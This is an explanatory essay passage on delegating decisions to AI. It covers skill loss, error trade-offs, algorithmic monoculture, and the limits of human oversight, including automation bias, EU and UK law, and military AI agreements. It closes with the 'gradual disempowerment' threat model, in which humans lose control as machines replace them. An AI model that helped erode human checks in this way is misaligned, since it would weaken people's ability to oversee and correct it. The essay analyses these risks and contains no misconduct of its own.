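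### Learning with the answers at hand

The colonoscopists in the Polish study were already skilled, whereas experiments with learners test whether people acquire a skill. Most of these experiments assign people at random, so they give stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study does.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils and four 90-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test without help. Another group used a version that gave hints and withheld the answer. They solved 127% more practice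 problems and did as well on the test as pupils who had worked alone.

The hints therefore prevented the harm but did not improve learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. As a result, they might not have noticed that they needed more practice.

Adults show a similar pattern after only a few minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some use GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for the others. The researchers had excluded people who could not solve basic fractions, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this screening by copying GPT-5's answers, which accounts for part of the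 gap.

A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, tested everyone beforehand without AI. The gap was smaller this time, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the group without AI 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Those who had the AI but ignored it did best, at 89%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect who they were.

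Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill programmers may need to check the machine's work. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

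How people used the assistant seemed to matter here too. Four programmers who let it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The second group seemed to understand the work better and took only a few minutes longer, but both groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own methods.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what years of AI use do to a person. They also measured skill without AI, which matters less if the AI is always available and right. In Nairobi, clinical officers who used AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time, so people may learn something from advice on their own work that they don't learn from ready-made answers.

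### Seventy mistakes instead of two hundred

Delegation can reduce the total number of mistakes even if people lose skill. Suppose a clinic's staff handle 10,000 cases a year and get 2% of them wrong. The 10,000 include 100 unusually hard cases, and the staff get 5% of those wrong. The clinic then installs a machine that handles the other 9,900 cases with an error rate of 0.5%, and the staff keep the hard ones. Because they get less practice, their error rate on hard cases rises from 5% to 20%.

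| | Mistakes in 9,900 ordinary cases | Mistakes in 100 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 195 | 5 | 200 |
| Machine, staff keep their skill | about 50 | 5 | about 55 |
| Machine, staff lose skill | about 50 | 20 | about 70 |

Total error falls from 2% to about 0.7%, although the staff have become four times as likely to get a hard case wrong. If they got every hard case wrong, the total would still be only about 150 mistakes. Training that preserved their skill would prevent another 15 mistakes a year, and the clinic could compare that benefit with the cost of the training.

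The result depends on counting all mistakes equally. The machine prevents about 145 ordinary mistakes and adds 15 in hard cases. If a mistake in a hard case does more than about ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the clinic was safer without the machine. The difference in harm could easily be that large in aviation, where a slightly rough landing and a stall over the ocean are both errors. The result also depends on the machine recognising the hard cases and passing them on, which the program on the 737 MAX could not do when its sensor failed.

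Correlated errors are the most serious threat to the result. Fifty mistakes spread over a year come to about one a week, and staff may catch some of them at follow-up visits. A faulty update that gets every case wrong causes about as many in two days. If a thousand clinics use the same program, the update causes about 50,000 mistakes, and no clinic can send its patients elsewhere. Staff everywhere may then have to take over the ordinary cases as well, after years without practice.

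An error rate measured in normal years would not include such a day. A hospital that tested the machine on 10,000 past cases could correctly report an error rate of 0.5% and still know very little about the chance that the machine would fail everywhere at once.

### Two firms and one program

Sharing a program can also do harm when the program works normally. Jon Kleinberg, a co-author of the New York bail study, and Manish Raghavan showed this with a mathematical model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They called such sharing a monoculture, after the planting of a single crop that one disease can destroy. In their model, firms that share a program can make worse decisions overall than if they relied on their own staff, even if the program is more accurate than any of the staff.

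In a simplified version, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm picks first. A manager ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, and the program does so 60% of the time. When either is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

If both firms use the program, they hire its top two applicants, and one of the firms gets the good applicant 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. If both rely on their managers, the first firm hires the good applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's manager judges the remaining two applicants independently and picks the good one 62.5% of the time. One of the firms therefore gets the good applicant 50% + (50% × 62.5%), or about 81%, of the time. The managers do slightly better as a pair because the second can correct the first one's mistake.

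Each firm nevertheless has a reason to adopt the program. When both firms use managers, each has about a 41% chance of getting the good applicant. A firm that switches alone raises its chance to 47.5% and cuts its rival's to 37.5%. The rival can raise its chance to 40% by switching too, which leaves both firms a little worse off than when they started.

The loss is small, and a more accurate program would remove it. If the program were right 70% of the time, two firms sharing it would get the good applicant 85% of the time, the same rate as if one used the original program and the other kept its manager. Regulators who worry about monoculture therefore have a reason to encourage different methods, which they can do without reducing the use of machines.

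### Flaws, patches and outages

Delegation can also make systems more complex, because each added safeguard is another part that someone must understand and maintain. Bainbridge noted that people cannot keep their attention on a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automated plant needs alarms. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails, and she thought some plants might need "alarms on alarms".

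The effect is less direct in software. AI tools have become good at finding flaws that attackers could exploit, which people then have to repair. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws to defend against has also roughly doubled.

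Repairs have not kept up with the flaws Anthropic's AI has found. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of these flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them. The flaws existed before the AI found them, so the software was already in a worse state than its owners knew. Finding them gave the owners more urgent work than they could finish.

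Hurried repairs can cause failures of their own. In November 2026 a series of outages led many people to suspect AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, describe what happened:

- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed around the world. The company traced the problem to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
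- On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network kept flights across the United States on the ground for more than four hours.
- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure. The clearest link to AI is at the NSA. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including some at the NSA, did not restart properly after technicians installed the repairs. The agency described the work as routine maintenance.

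The link between AI and the outages is therefore indirect. AI found old flaws, people hurried to repair them, and at least one repair seems to have taken a network down. The outages show how a machine that speeds up one stage of the work can overload the people responsible for the next, but they don't show that machines made bad decisions.

### Can AI make systems simpler?

AI can also help people understand complex systems. The seven programmers who asked only about concepts had to write and correct the code themselves, but the assistant could explain an unfamiliar library whenever they got stuck. An engineer who inherits an old program that nobody remembers can use AI in the same way. If Arbesman is right that no one person understands a modern system, a machine that can explain any part on request makes it much easier for people to understand more of it.

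Machines can also help remove complexity. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used an AI tool developed at Stanford to search the city's laws for every report officials were required to write, a task that would have taken staff far longer by hand. He then proposed abolishing or combining more than a third of these requirements.

Whether people use AI this way depends on who benefits. A government that can process a complicated form cheaply has less reason to shorten it, and a taxpayer whose software fills in the form may stop complaining about it. In San Francisco, the tool could find the reports, but city officials had to decide which ones people still needed.

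## Can people oversee machine decisions, and who answers for them?

The usual safeguard for decisions delegated to machines is to have a person review them. In Utah, doctors check the prescriptions that a chatbot renews, and California requires a health professional to confirm any refusal of care. But if reviewers approve everything, their review protects nobody, and the reviewer's signature makes the machine's decision look like a person's.

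*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop". A loan officer who must approve each loan is in the loop, and one who only has a veto is on the loop. People over the loop set the goals and check overall results. Checking overall results takes the least work per decision, but it reveals harm to individuals only after a delay. A bank manager who sees only monthly default rates may never learn that the program confused an applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name.

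### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to check each decision. An officer who has to check 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including opening the file. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, raised a similar problem with human review of decisions to ban Gmail accounts. He said it may fail because reviewers "have many cases to review" and people may not be good at judging such cases anyway, in remarks quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

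The officer also needs information the program did not have, or at least a way to check what it had. If she sees only the score and the income figure behind it, she can't discover that the income belongs to someone else. She has to know the benefit rules and the program's typical mistakes. She also needs the authority to overrule the program without asking permission or risking her job. If she has to write a page of reasons each time she reverses a decision and nothing when she accepts one, she will probably accept most of them.

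Even a reviewer with all of this can make the results worse. Suppose a program makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. The reviewer reverses half of the wrong decisions, but also 3% of the 9,800 right ones. She removes 100 mistakes and adds 294, so 394 decisions end up wrong. If the program is wrong at a rate *e*, and the reviewer reverses a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones, the review reduces mistakes only if

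*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With *e* at 2% and *c* at 50%, she can reverse about 1% of the right decisions before she adds more errors than she removes. If the program improves until it is wrong 0.5% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.25%. A reviewer of a better program must therefore be more selective, although she sees fewer mistakes to learn from.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when other evidence shows it is wrong, leads people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for the result.

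Training people to be critical of AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors.

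Three errors in six is a high rate. Because no group worked without AI, the trial does not show that the doctors would have done better alone. But nobody had told them to follow the advice, and they had other sources to check it against.

Showing a machine's sources can both help and harm the same reviewer's judgment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology first answered medical questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

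The sources made a large difference when the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the questions with misleading sources may also have been the hardest. Still, a reviewer who reads the evidence carefully can be misled by evidence that only appears to support the AI's answer.

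Explanations have a similarly mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what had influenced the AI did not solve the problem. According to a review of such research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. People can easily check a route through a maze by tracing it, but an explanation of why a patient will probably need 17 days of care is much harder to check.

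### Rejecting good advice

People also reject machines that outperform them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants in their experiments chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's, for example forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily. In later experiments, the researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

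Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). When people estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, they relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than the public did, and their accuracy suffered. The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. People may start with too much trust in an algorithm and then lose too much of it after seeing a mistake.

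In recent work with language models, the same people show both tendencies. When Chanda's doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, but only 34% of the time if they thought none did. The clinical officers in Nairobi also ignored much of the good advice they received. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), doctors are sceptical of language models largely because they cannot see how the model gathered the evidence for its conclusion.

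A reviewer may also have biases that the machine lacks. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some chose alone, some had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

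Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the program's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the program was biased. Choosing at random would have matched the program's choice about half the time, so these reviewers were not approving its advice automatically, but they failed to resist the biased program more than the fair one. The fair program reduced gender bias but not bias about nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

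### When reviewers catch the mistake

The best evidence that human review can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a program scores the risk and a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made the program show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

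These workers had much of what the benefits officer lacked. They had heard the caller's account, which the program did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. They were professionals, and they could overrule the score.

A simpler remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but it takes longer, and the order may not always matter. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

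Organisations can also measure whether their reviewers notice mistakes. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record how often screeners spot them. A bank could similarly plant faulty refusals in its officers' queue. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argued that the EU should require tests of human oversight. In their own experiment, people had not learned to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

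### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight they are assigned, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. A government criticised for using an unreliable risk score can reply that a judge always makes the final decision. The company that sold the score can say it was only advice, and the judge can say that the government supplied it.

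Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that it is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it. This process would catch faults that no individual reviewer can repair. A clerk who checked one Robodebt letter could have corrected that debt, but could not have changed the rule of averaging income.

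The Allegheny study shows that Green's first objection does not hold everywhere. His proposal allows for such exceptions, since the county could offer the study as evidence. A harder problem is that the evidence for an algorithm would often come from the agency that wants it. Public approval is also slow, and officials might keep a worse human procedure that nobody has ever asked them to justify.

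### Article 22 and a German credit score

European law has relied on human review since before Green wrote. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is still lawful if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

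A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by paying an employee to click "approve" on every automated refusal. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities therefore exclude token human involvement and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only an outline and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company could have been made to explain the score, because the lender did not know how it was calculated and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

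Under the ruling, what matters is who determines the outcome, not who signs the letter. The judges left open how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to determine the outcome. They noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but a bank that overrules the score in one case out of five might argue that its officers decide. In a 2025 case about an Austrian customer refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, the court added that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how the program used their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

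Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

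Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness is not enough. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

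### What counts as human involvement in Britain?

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, a company has generally been able to let a program make significant decisions about people, provided the company tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

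Because these safeguards mostly come after the decision, they are worth most to people with the time and confidence to use them.

The Act improves on the old wording in one respect, because it counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An employee who just clicks a button therefore does not take the decision outside the rules. But ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, subject to Parliament's approval. The intelligence services have a much looser test, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If banks were under that test, a refusal would not count as entirely automated even if the officer who had a day to reverse it never opened the file.

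### Humans in military decisions

Governments have begun to make similar promises to each other about war. On 20 November 2026, after President Trump met China's President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

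The broad version would seem to forbid a warship's defensive guns from firing at incoming missiles automatically, as they already can, while the narrow version would allow it. Neither version specifies how much time or information the human must have. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

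Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. The White House did put an earlier agreement in a written statement, after President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Even a written statement is not a treaty, and neither side can easily check what the other's software does.

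### Who is to blame?

When a machine's decision harms someone and no reviewer stopped it, it may be unclear who should answer for the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible, because people should answer only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility. But a machine that learns from experience may follow rules that no programmer wrote and no operator can see. For example, a lending program might learn to refuse people who apply late at night, even though the programmer did not choose that rule and the bank may not know it exists.

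Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was more worried that people would blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, one of her cases, much of the public criticism fell on the pilots rather than on a system that had left them unprepared to take over. An officer with 72 seconds for each case is in the same position, since her name is on decisions she had no real chance to check.

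Courts can often hold the makers and users of machines liable without deciding who deserves blame. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have predicted, and the law can treat machines similarly. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, also covers software. Under the directive, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

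A court can also divide responsibility between a machine's user and its maker. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car drove through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. Although the driver admitted that he had not been watching the road, a jury in August 2025 held him only 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment, and the company said it would appeal.

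These cases answer Matthias only in part, because they show that somebody can be made to pay, whereas he was asking who is morally at fault. One reply is that a company already makes a blameworthy choice when it releases a machine it cannot predict. This is persuasive if the company skipped obvious tests, but less so if it tested carefully and the machine did far less harm overall than the people it replaced. Liability also works best for large harms with an identifiable victim. An applicant who is wrongly charged an extra £100 for a loan is unlikely to sue, even if the same happened to a million others.

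### Many sensible decisions

People can lose control of machine decisions even when every decision has a competent reviewer and a company that pays for any mistakes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without any machine seizing power. They expect it to happen as firms, governments and individuals replace people with machines wherever the machines become more competitive.

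They argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Workers receive about 60% of America's national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to pay people and then sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers who can earn. If machines did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

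Suppose ten government departments each replace their clerks with a program that is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Clerks can refuse to carry out an unlawful order, or at least leak it to a newspaper. Each department can reasonably judge that losing its own check matters little, because the other nine still have clerks. Once all ten have switched, a minister who gives an unlawful order needs no clerk's cooperation. Nobody decided to remove the check from the whole government, and a review of any one program would have found nothing wrong.

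Like the defence scholar Richard Danzig, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this hard to resist. They add that companies that grow rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People might remain well off while their share of economic power shrinks. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford land, energy and food. Kaczynski also predicted a drift into dependence, but he said less about why each step would be attractive and how changes in one part of society would weaken resistance in another.

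*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power, and that this combination is not inevitable. A serious accident or a wave of unemployment could lead voters to demand limits long before they lost the power to impose them. Kulveit and colleagues consider the suggestion that people would notice and coordinate, and reply that the same pressures would also act on the governments and media through which people coordinate.

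Another objection is that people could keep their influence through ownership and law. Citizens could own shares in the companies that run the machines, receive income without working, and still vote. Each could also have an AI adviser that warns of threats to their interests. But property and voting rights last only as long as those with power respect them, and good advice gives citizens no bargaining power.

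Governments funded largely by oil depend less on taxing people's work, so they offer a partial test of how a government behaves when it needs its people less. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after following individual countries over many decades, and Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. But even the richest oil state still needs soldiers, police and clerks, so there is no example yet of a government that needs hardly anyone.
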